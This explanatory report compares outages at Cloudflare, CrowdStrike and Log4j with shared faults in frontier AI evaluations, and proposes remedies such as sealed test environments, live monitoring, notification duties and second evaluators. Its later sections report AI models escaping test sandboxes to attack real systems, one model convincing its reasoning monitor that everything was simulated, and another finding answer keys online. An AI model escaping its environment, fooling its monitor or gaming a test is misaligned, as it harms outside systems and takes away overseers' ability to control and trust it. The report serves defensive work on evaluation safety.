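Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On November 18, 2025, its staff changed the permissions on an internal database. The change worked as intended but also affected a program that queried the database every five minutes to write a file. The query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it began returning duplicate rows.

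The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. It normally held about 60, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software reading it could handle. Cloudflare sends each new file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. The bad file therefore spread just as fast, and it crashed the software that handles web traffic.

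Cloudflare (2025) explains why its engineers took about three hours to stop the outage. They were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one when it ran on an old part. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers and has no connection to Cloudflare's network, went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected that someone was attacking both.

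Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the same bad file made the two versions fail differently. Visitors to websites on the new version saw an error page. Websites on the old version stayed up, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real people, while customers who didn't use it noticed nothing.

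The usual defence is a staged release. The operator sends a change to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and sends it to more, automatically restoring the previous version if something breaks. Cloudflare already released new software this way, but not configuration files. InfoQ (2026) reports that another fast global configuration change caused a second outage on December 5, which affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to stage configuration changes as well. In May 2026, it announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages.

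A staged release could have kept the November failure very small. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, about ten minutes after the network began to fail. If each new file had gone to only 1% of machines for its first 15 minutes, the other 99% might never have received the bad one. But the file is replaced every five minutes, so each new one would be out of date before most machines got it. A check for crashes alone would also have missed the zero scores on the old version.

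### Outages close together in November 2026

A year later, seven large organisations had technical failures within six days. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of them with the explanation each organisation gave.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | A dormant Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
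| November 13 | FAA | A new router that flooded an older network with messages |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A "technology issue" |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue with sign-ins |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

Many people suspected an attack, but the government and the companies maintained that there was no evidence of one or of any link between the outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

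Microsoft's email outage and the FAA's network outage fail the counterfactual test for a shared cause, because fixing the fault behind one would not have prevented the other. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a defect in the particular Windows configuration that its email service used. The defect caused trouble only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another product had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The company that maintains the FAA's network blamed two incompatible types of router for the outage that grounded flights.

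Several large outages fall in the same week by chance more often than people expect. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, records a little more than one large US outage a week and had recorded four in the week discussed. If outages happened at random at an average of 1.1 a week, four or more would occur in about 2.6% of weeks, or once or twice a year. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four, which is more than this calculation predicts, so outages seem to cluster a little. One of those weeks was Christmas, when several services may have been under strain for the same ordinary reason.

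The outages may also have been linked more weakly, by pressure to patch software quickly. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI tools now find faster than companies can repair them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's outage happened because some systems failed to restart after security patching, but that explains only one of the seven outages. Gioino points out that Downdetector's data can't settle the question, because it shows complaints and not causes. Ongoing pressure to patch quickly makes many organisations more fragile, but that doesn't show that one fault brought several of them down.

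One failure that week was shared. The bug at JPMorgan Chase also delayed transactions at other large banks, because money moves between them. The week had more than one fault but fewer faults than affected banks, so neither the timing of the failures nor the number of banks affected showed how many faults there were. Timing was an equally poor guide in Irregular's case, where one misconfigured test environment led to announcements spread over 50 days.

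The FAA case also shows a limit of staged releases. According to *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026), technicians had installed the same type of device on the network at least 68 times without a problem. Even if 1 installation in 100 goes wrong, 68 in a row will succeed about half the time. The failure was serious because it affected primary and backup lines in 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres.

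### A faulty update for 8.5 million computers

Cloudflare's bad file reached only its own machines, whereas the security company CrowdStrike sent its bad file to its customers' machines. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack techniques. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

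CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a file format that had 21 fields, while the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had a program that checked each file before release. It approved this one because it, like the file, wrongly expected 21 values.

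Many customers thought they had protected themselves by running a version of Falcon one or two releases behind the newest, which gave other people time to discover any bugs. But that choice applied only to the software, and the small data files that the software read went to everybody at once. Cloudflare had left the same gap. Both companies were careful with code but much less careful with the data that the code read.

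CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

### Log4Shell, a flaw that its owners did not know they had

CrowdStrike's customers knew that they used its software, but in December 2021 thousands of organisations had to find out whether they used Log4j, a free, volunteer-maintained component that Java programs use to record events.

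Log4j had a feature that treated certain text as an instruction. If an attacker typed a specially written line into a search box or chat window, and the program recorded it, Log4j would download and run code from a computer the attacker chose. The attacker could take over a server this way without a password. The feature dated from 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw, later known as Log4Shell, in November 2021.

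Installing a new version of Log4j fixed the flaw, but finding where it was needed was much harder. A company might buy an accounting program whose developers had never chosen Log4j but had used a reporting component, which used a file-handling component, which used Log4j. In the main public collection of Java software, Google's engineers counted more than 17,000 packages that contained the vulnerable code, most of them through another package.

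Each of those products needed its own update, and many organisations had to update twice because the first fix was incomplete. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

AWS could end its outage by repairing its own systems, but nobody could end Log4Shell from one place, because the volunteers who wrote Log4j did not control the copies or have a list of who had them.

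### How users find out that they are exposed

The software industry has two tools for this problem, and they work best together.

The first is the vulnerability advisory. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix. The flaw then gets a number in a public register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), along with a description and the affected versions. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Suppliers, customers and government agencies can use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw.

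The other tool is a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, including components inside other components. A customer with this list can compare it with the register automatically. If the accounting program's list includes Log4j 2.14, and the advisory covers that version, the customer knows within seconds that the program may be exposed. Without the list, the customer has to ask the supplier, who may have to ask its own suppliers. In May 2021, a US executive order began pushing the federal government's suppliers towards such lists, but few organisations had usable ones when Log4Shell appeared seven months later.

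A match doesn't prove a product is unsafe, because the product may never use the vulnerable part of the component. Lists also go out of date, and some suppliers leave components out.

Advisories also help attackers. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a recent Google report, which found that hackers were using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws those patches fix. Customers therefore have to install patches quickly, which leaves less time for a staged release. Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on patching, which followed an urgent October security alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

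### Which AI tests resemble which failures

An external evaluator that runs several developers' models in one live environment resembles a cloud provider, while one that gives away a harness or a set of questions resembles the maintainers of Log4j. CrowdStrike falls between the two, and its closest counterpart is a tool that evaluators run themselves but someone else can change remotely.

| Software failure | Similar arrangement in AI testing | Who is affected | What a repair requires |
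|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Several developers' models run in one evaluator's live environment | Every client whose tests use the faulty part | The evaluator repairs one environment |
| Cloudflare, CrowdStrike | The supplier of an AI grader or list of settings updates it for everyone | Everyone who runs a test after the change | The supplier restores the old version, and users rerun their tests |
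| Log4Shell | Many organisations copy the same harness or questions | Anyone who uses a faulty copy, whether or not the supplier knows them | Every user finds the fault, updates the copy and reruns the tests |

Irregular's test environment is an example of the first arrangement. Irregular could protect all its customers by sealing its own systems, much as AWS could restore one address record. It could also work out which customers to warn, since it knew whose models it had tested.

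UK AISI can't do this so easily with its free toolkit, Inspect, because anyone can download a copy. Nor can the maintainers of public benchmarks such as CVE-Bench.

AI graders fit the middle row. Suppose three evaluators send their transcripts to the same commercial model for grading, and the company that makes it releases a new version that is slightly more lenient about instructions for making weapons. All three evaluators' results change at the same time, although none of them has changed its own tests. An evaluator can avoid this by requesting a fixed version of the grader, if the company offers one, but it then keeps any fault in that version.

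Hidden dependencies are likely in all three arrangements. For example, a developer that didn't know a government evaluator had built its alignment tests on Anthropic's free tool Petri would be in the same position as the company that bought the accounting program.

An evaluator can also stage releases as software companies do, by trying a new environment with one client before offering it to the rest. This works better when faults are easy to see. The break-ins at Irregular were so rare that even a first stage of 5,000 simulations would probably not have produced one.

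### Where the comparison is weak

When a cloud service fails, its customers can't work, so they complain at once. If an evaluator's systems go down, a developer may have to delay a release, which is expensive but doesn't give anyone a false belief about the model. If the evaluator's test is wrong, the developer may release the model on time and with too much confidence in it. An automated test detected Cloudflare's network failure after about ten minutes. Irregular's environment had been letting models out for about six months before anyone noticed, and a false pass could go unnoticed for even longer.

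The closest parallels are the less famous parts of these outages, in which a system kept running but produced wrong results. Cloudflare's old software gave every visitor a score of zero, and AWS's account-checking system sent invalid answers that its backup plan didn't allow for. Most of what cloud engineers know about redundancy concerns systems that stop, which are easier to deal with than systems that keep running and give wrong results.

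Repairing a cloud service also restores it straight away, but repairing a test doesn't correct the results it has already produced. Someone has to find the system cards that cite those results and rerun the tests, perhaps on a version of the model that the evaluator can no longer access. Evaluators have a harder task than the technicians who repaired computers after the CrowdStrike outage, who could easily see which ones had crashed.

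Cloud customers can also prepare to switch from one AWS region to another, because the regions offer roughly the same services. AI developers seldom have a similar backup, because few evaluators could replace one another.

The largest gap is in how people learn about faults. No public register of errors in AI evaluations appears to exist. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems, but a faulty answer key that hasn't yet harmed anyone would not normally belong there. Developers and evaluators instead announce errors in blog posts, software updates and replies to journalists. OpenAI published a thorough warning about SWE-bench Verified, but someone reading an older system card that cites the benchmark would find the warning only by chance.

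Even a careful reader might not know which results an announcement affects. When Anthropic updated its version of SecureBio's virology exam, the exam kept its name, but two Anthropic models swapped places in the ranking. Software advisories prevent this confusion by specifying version numbers.

Part of this gap in disclosure is justified. A software maintainer can publish the details of a flaw once most users have installed the fix, and old versions matter less over time. An evaluator that published a faulty question about handling viruses, with the corrected answer, could spoil the question for future tests and might give away dangerous information. It could still disclose which version of a test was faulty and whether its scores were too high or too low.

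## Ways to stop one error reaching every developer

After the 2026 break-ins, developers and evaluators focused on keeping models inside their test environments. That makes another break-in less likely but does little about false passes, and several developers still depend on the same evaluators. The table compares the main remedies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Remedy | Failure it would prevent | Main cost | Who has adopted it |
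|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the environment is sealed | Break-ins through an open connection | Skilled work before every evaluation | Anthropic, which also asks it of its testers |
| Live monitoring | Break-ins that the check didn't prevent | False alarms and interrupted runs | Anthropic; OpenAI has set a target |
| A duty to notify every client | Repeats after somebody finds a fault | Little money, some embarrassment | Nobody is known to have a binding one |
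| Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators | Bias towards a developer | Paperwork | The AI Evaluator Forum, voluntarily |
| Supervision of widely used evaluators | Repeated or concealed faults | Inspectors and compliance staff | Financial regulators, for banks' suppliers |
| A second evaluator with a different method | False passes | Another contract, another party with access | Some developers, for some risks |
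| Evaluators embedded in the company | Faults in the developer's own testing and supervision | Staff time and security vetting | Anthropic, and OpenAI in part |

### Sealing the test environment

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them under new rules by August 31. It asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and says it also follows them internally.

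By default, hacking tests now have no internet access. Their only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys are kept outside the test environment. Someone must verify this setup before every evaluation. The evaluator also has the model check the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator tells the model to stop and report any successful escape.

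An escape attempt could find indirect routes like those out of Irregular's environment. It is also more efficient than reading old transcripts, because each attempt is aimed at finding a way out. But a few attempts aren't enough. If a model finds a certain route in 1 of every 200 attempts, a firm has about a 10% chance of finding it with 20 attempts and a 95% chance with 600. A firm that already runs thousands of simulations can run 600 more, though they may be hard to fit into a job due in two or three days.

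The check also depends on the model reporting what it finds. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that people as well as AI systems test the controls. It also advises evaluators to expect models to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

Anthropic's published rules don't specify who verifies the setup. If only the evaluator does, it may overlook the same route out of the environment when checking it as it did when building it. Suppose the evaluator and the developer each find 80% of open routes. Together they miss 4% if their checks are independent, but nearly 20% if both use the same checklist. To make the checks less alike, the evaluator could try to get out of the environment from inside while the developer watches from outside for traffic leaving it. The developer would need access to the evaluator's systems,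 which the evaluator may be reluctant to give because other clients use them.

Anthropic also requires evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Two of the Claude models that broke out of Irregular's environment had lost contact with their intended targets. The solvability check is also the only item on Anthropic's list that should make false passes rarer, because impossible tasks lower every model's score.

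### Scope and live monitoring

Every prompt must now specify the model's targets, what it may do to them and which networks are off limits. Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that real websites are simulated. This change takes almost no effort, but it won't be enough for long tests, because reminders to stay within scope had much less effect on Claude after only three turns.

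A monitor configured with the run's scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the computer carries it out.

Blocking harmful actions is better than sending a quick alert about them. According to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models do something worrying. That would be much faster than the three days UK AISI took in July. But a 30-minute alert might still have come too late for some of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package, which was online for less than an hour.

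Most actions in a hacking test look like attacks, so a monitor that judges actions by whether they look like attacks will struggle. It is easier to check where the traffic is going. The three agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Mythos 5 in effect convinced the AI monitor that read its reasoning that everything was simulated, which a model can't do to a simple rule of this kind. Whoever writes the list still has to choose the addresses carefully. Frontier Security's list included GitHub, where Kimi K3 found the answers.

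AI monitors can also become a shared point of failure. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his statement and the agencies' warning against relying on AI alone. If several evaluators use the same commercial model as a monitor, an attack that it misses for one client will probably get past it for the others.

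The new measures have already turned up problems. Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in to an outside system, and no model had broken through the sandbox. Still, Irregular was evidently not alone in making setup mistakes, and an evaluator that finds nothing wrong with its environments should wonder whether it checked them properly.

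### What Irregular and OpenAI delivered

Irregular paused the affected tests, repaired the environment and cut off internet access. It published an account on August 14, but Centers (2026) points out in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that the account leaves out how many times a model attacked something real. Other evaluators can't see the repair, so they would learn more from the white paper on safe testing that Irregular promised.

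The review of outside testing that OpenAI promised in August was also meant to cover how login details are handled and how incidents are reported. The company planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and rival developers within weeks to improve shared practice. Outsiders can't tell what the review changed. Anthropic's rules are easier to assess because they are public, but readers can't tell from them how many testers have signed up or what happens to a tester that breaks them.

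### Whether hacking tests should use the internet

Sealing the environment prevents shared break-ins, but it also makes the test less realistic. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". If every evaluator seals its tests in the same way, every score may be too low for the same reason, which could contribute to models from several developers passing when they should have failed.

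However, a generation of experience supports isolating tests. Claims Journal notes that technology firms have long isolated the environments in which they examine dangerous software so that it can't damage anyone else's systems. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to "put this genie back in the box", since models are being tested on the internet whether or not anyone intends it. That is a good reason to monitor tests better, but it doesn't justify connecting more tests to the internet.

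Anthropic's compromise is to keep tests offline by default. If an evaluator needs internet access for an unreleased model, the two organisations first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope. This seems sensible, and an evaluator could use the exceptions to measure how much the default affects results. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of offline runs, and in 46% of runs with internet access, which are few and closely supervised. The evaluator can report that the offline test understates the model's ability by about 6 percentage points, and keep most of its tests offline. It would need enough supervised runs to be sure that the gap wasn't chance, because with 100 runs of each kind, a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

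### Telling every client

Notification can't prevent the first incident, but it can prevent later ones. It also makes sharing an evaluator an advantage, because one developer's discovery can protect the others. Suppose four developers use one environment and each has a 50% chance of noticing an open connection before its own model gets out. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, each has a 50% chance of being exposed. If anyone who notices tells the evaluator, and the evaluator immediately tells the rest, all four are exposed only when nobody notices, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). That figure would be much higher if they all ran the same checks and overlooked the same things.

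Irregular warned its other clients within days in July, but no known rule required it to. A developer could put this duty in its contract, for example by giving the evaluator 24 hours to tell every client that used the faulty test and any outsider whose systems a model had entered. The notice needs to give only the fault, the test and the dates. It can leave out the name of the client whose model exposed the fault, since developers may object to revealing their confidential work to competitors.

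Having an evaluator warn every developer it works with about an error costs little. The main difficulty is getting everyone to agree, since a clause in one developer's contract can't require the evaluator to warn the others. The evaluator can solve this by putting the same clause in all its contracts.

A common report format would also help, and could record the test version, when it was faulty, whether the fault made scores too high or too low, and which published results relied on that version. Software advisories already work roughly like this. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. A fault in an evaluator's test calls for both, because the evaluator's other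 clients need to know quickly and somebody needs to count the faults.

The last steps in the three agencies' October guidance are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near misses, in which such an incident was a foreseeable risk but didn't happen. An open connection that no model has used yet would probably count as a near miss. Including near misses is valuable because Irregular's fault was present long before most of its clients had an incident to report.

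A false pass fits neither definition. If a grader overlooks dangerous answers, no agent has escaped anyone's control, so a company could follow the guidance fully and tell no one. Some researchers would define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's safety argument, and would give companies 24 hours to notify the government. That definition would cover a faulty grader, but it might also cover every broken benchmark question. It would be better to limit the reporting duty to errors that could change a conclusion, for instance by moving a model across a threshold.

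None of this is compulsory. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for advanced AI.) The bulletin refers to the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but doesn't mention evaluators. OpenAI's proposed reporting scheme is also voluntary, so it might not have made Google confirm its incidents any sooner.

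### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent and includes a checklist. After Bak-Coleman criticised the independence of the Forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed to the standard in reply. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman then searched it for loopholes.

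The most convincing criticism of AEF-1 is that its disclosure rule on jobs covers only current employment. Evaluators state whether any of their staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. The rule doesn't cover somebody who left the company last month or has an offer from it, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the checklist question was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told its readers anyway, but another evaluator could answer "No" without disclosing the job discussions elsewhere.

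Another gap is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under test but only requires disclosure if a rival owns part of the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. The post also criticises how the standard treats relatives and friends, donors with stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' hopes of future access.

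The Forum doesn't appear to have answered the second post, which was only two days old on December 5. It could close the gap on recent jobs with one sentence, with little downside, because disclosing a past job needn't disqualify anyone. Future access is a harder problem, because no evaluator's policy can stop a developer from choosing a different evaluator next time.

These loopholes matter for shared errors because the Forum's twelve members may all use the same checklist. If it misses one kind of conflict of interest, it misses it for all of them, and each can truthfully report that it met the standard. Closing every loophole would still leave most shared faults in place. Irregular's connection, for example, would have been just as open if its staff had no ties to Anthropic.

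Technical standards carry a bigger risk of causing a shared error. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides guidance for outside evaluators. It was produced by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute expects agreed practice to make evaluations easier to compare. That would be useful, but if a standard fixed the budget for hacking tests at 10 million tokens, every evaluator that complied would underestimate the strongest models, and their agreement would make the results seem reliable.

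A standard can avoid spreading one error to every developer by specifying what evaluators have to show and leaving the method open. For example, it could require evidence that performance had stopped rising by the time the evaluator stopped the test, instead of fixing a budget for the test. It can safely be strict about records, version numbers, environment checks and the correction of old results, because variety in those has no benefit.

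Accreditation would have an outside body check the evaluators themselves. Ordinary testing laboratories can seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accredited laboratories take part in comparisons where several of them measure the same sample, and if they find that earlier work was faulty, they must notify customers and recall results where necessary. Both practices would transfer well to AI. For the comparisons, evaluators could all test the same model with planted faults, which would show whether they miss the same ones. Researchers have also proposed grading AI audits on a four-level scale, from short audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These are still proposals. If accreditation were expensive, it would make it harder for new evaluators to compete with established ones, which would increase the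 concentration that lets one evaluator's mistakes affect many developers.

### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because many banks depend on the same few technology companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers. Regulators use the registers to identify critical suppliers, based partly on how many important firms rely on each one and how easily those firms could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's cloud business. A lead overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them, recommend changes, and impose penalties if they don't cooperate.

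In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system. The supplier then has to test how it would cope with serious disruption and report major incidents to regulators and the firms affected. AI evaluators have no similar duty to notify every client.

A register of evaluators would be cheap, and it would show which developers share an evaluator, something outsiders now have to piece together from system cards. Irregular would be an obvious candidate for supervision because at least four frontier developers use it for one kind of test. A supervisor entitled to incident reports would also have known in August how many faults had led to the developers' separate announcements.

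The model fits evaluators less well in other ways. Regulators designed these regimes mainly for suppliers that stop working or suffer a cyberattack. An inspector can check whether an evaluator sealed its network, but would need rare expertise to judge whether its biology questions are hard enough. Compliance work that Amazon could easily handle could overwhelm a non-profit with a few dozen staff. A supervisor could limit the burden by starting with only the register, incident reports and a yearly inspection of live environments. It would also have to decide what to do about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that several developers use and whose free software is on computers the institute doesn't control.

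### Second evaluators, rotation and new entrants

A second evaluator with a different method is the most direct protection against a false pass. In the earlier example, two evaluators who shared a method both missed 6.8% of faults, while a pair whose methods shared only half their hard faults missed 3.6%. The developer has to pay for another team, prepare another round of access and resolve disagreements between the two. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to host several organisations and to encourage evaluators to say publicly where their conclusions differ. If evaluators didn't disclose their differences, the developer could choose the opinion it prefers.

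Using more evaluators also creates more environments that could be misconfigured. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Kimi K3 case arose at Frontier Security and did not involve Irregular. If four firms had split Irregular's work, a mistake at one would have reached fewer developers, but each firm would have had to seal its own network.

Every extra evaluator also gives thieves another place to steal access to a model without safeguards. If each evaluator has a 1% chance of a theft each year, a developer that hires five faces a 4.9% chance. This is a good argument against giving five evaluators the same access, but a weaker one against adding a second evaluator who only needs to interview users or read records. Developers could give the unprotected model to just one or two evaluators.

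Critics quoted by Johnson ask why developers rely on little-known non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research when established cybersecurity firms exist. Such firms know how to isolate a network and would probably bring different habits, which is the reason to add a second evaluator. But Irregular is a security firm too, so hiring one doesn't guarantee either benefit. Most of these firms also wouldn't know how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer.

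Rotation means changing evaluators at fixed intervals. The EU requires banks and listed companies to change their auditors, normally after ten years. That is far too long for AI, but a developer could change its main evaluator for each risk every two or three major releases. The new evaluator would have no reason to defend its predecessor's results and would sometimes find mistakes in them. No frontier developer is known to have such a rule.

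Rotating evaluators limits the spread of some faults better than others. If four developers rotate among four evaluators, an open connection at any one evaluator exposes only one developer at a time. But if one evaluator's method produces false passes, every developer will have relied on it after four turns, and some of those results may still be in use. Each change also loses the evaluator's knowledge of the developer, such as the knowledge METR has built up at Anthropic.

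New evaluators need money before they can join a rotation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that charitable funding is too small and unpredictable, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising it and providing the initial money. Evaluators would then not depend on any single developer for funding. However, the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so evaluators might still avoid conclusions that all the companies would dislike. If one set of experts chose the recipients, the fund could also end up financing many organisations that work in much the same way.

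Public grants would remove developers' influence over evaluators' funding, but developers would still control access to unreleased models. A grant programme would therefore work better if developers also promised a few places in each round of testing to organisations they had never used, perhaps starting with less sensitive tests. The programme should favour applicants whose methods differ from those of existing evaluators, since another evaluator using the same methods would add little.

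### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Much of the danger also depends on how a company supervises the models it uses internally. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its point about timing is correct, though Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator and would benefit from demand for them.

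*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It also suggests that evaluators' access can be more secure than in ordinary outside testing. This partly addresses the worry about theft, since an evaluator who works on the developer's systems has less need to keep sensitive material elsewhere.

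Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of its four embedded assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

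Embedding an evaluator inside Anthropic would have helped with Anthropic's side of the 2026 failure. Somebody with an employee's access could have noticed the broken exit command, the lack of live monitoring and the unverified statement that the models were offline. The open connection was at Irregular, so an embedded evaluator would not have seen it unless the job included checking Anthropic's other testers, which someone should probably do.

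Embedding evaluators inside developers could also deepen the dependence it is meant to correct. An evaluator who spends months inside a company makes friends there, may be offered a job, and loses far more than one contract if the company ends the arrangement. Few organisations can supply staff who will pass the security vetting, so the same ones may work inside several developers. They would then be well placed to spot a fault that all of those developers share, but a confidentiality agreement with each could prevent them from warning the others. The agreements should therefore allow an evaluator to report a fault in a shared test or tool to everyone who uses it.

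### A choice for a developer with a limited budget

Suppose a developer releases one model a year and uses one evaluator, whose hacking tests have a 10% chance per year of causing a break-in. The chance that the new model has a dangerous ability is 20%, and the evaluator misses such an ability 10% of the time, so the chance of a false pass is 2%.

The developer should first rewrite its prompts to set a clear scope and add a notification clause to its contract, since both cost almost nothing. It can then afford two of three larger measures. Checking the environment itself before each evaluation would prevent 80% of break-ins. Live monitoring would stop half of any that remained. A second evaluator with a different method would cut the chance of a false pass to 0.7% (20% × 3.6%), but if that evaluator also runs hacking tests, its environment adds another 10% chance of a break-in.

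| Measures | Chance of a break-in | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Check and monitoring | 1% | 2% |
| Check and second evaluator | 4% | 0.7% |
| Monitoring and second evaluator | 9.8% | 0.7% |

On these figures, either pair should include the check. Combining a second evaluator with monitoring instead of the check leaves the same chance of a false pass but more than twice the chance of a break-in. This depends on the check working better than the monitor, which is plausible for a fault like Irregular's, where the way out existed before the model started looking for it.

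The choice between monitoring and a second evaluator depends on how much harm a false pass would do compared with a break-in. Compared with monitoring, a second evaluator raises the chance of a break-in by about 3 percentage points and lowers the chance of a false pass by about 1.3 points. It is the better choice if a false pass would do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a break-in. If its method needs no live network, as with a panel of biologists, it is the better choice even if a false pass would do only about 0.8 times as much harm.

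The second evaluator is clearly the better choice for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Monitoring is probably worth more for a modest update to a model whose abilities are already well known, because the chance of a new dangerous ability is far below 20%. Monitoring is probably also worth more if the developer would launch on schedule whatever the second evaluator found.
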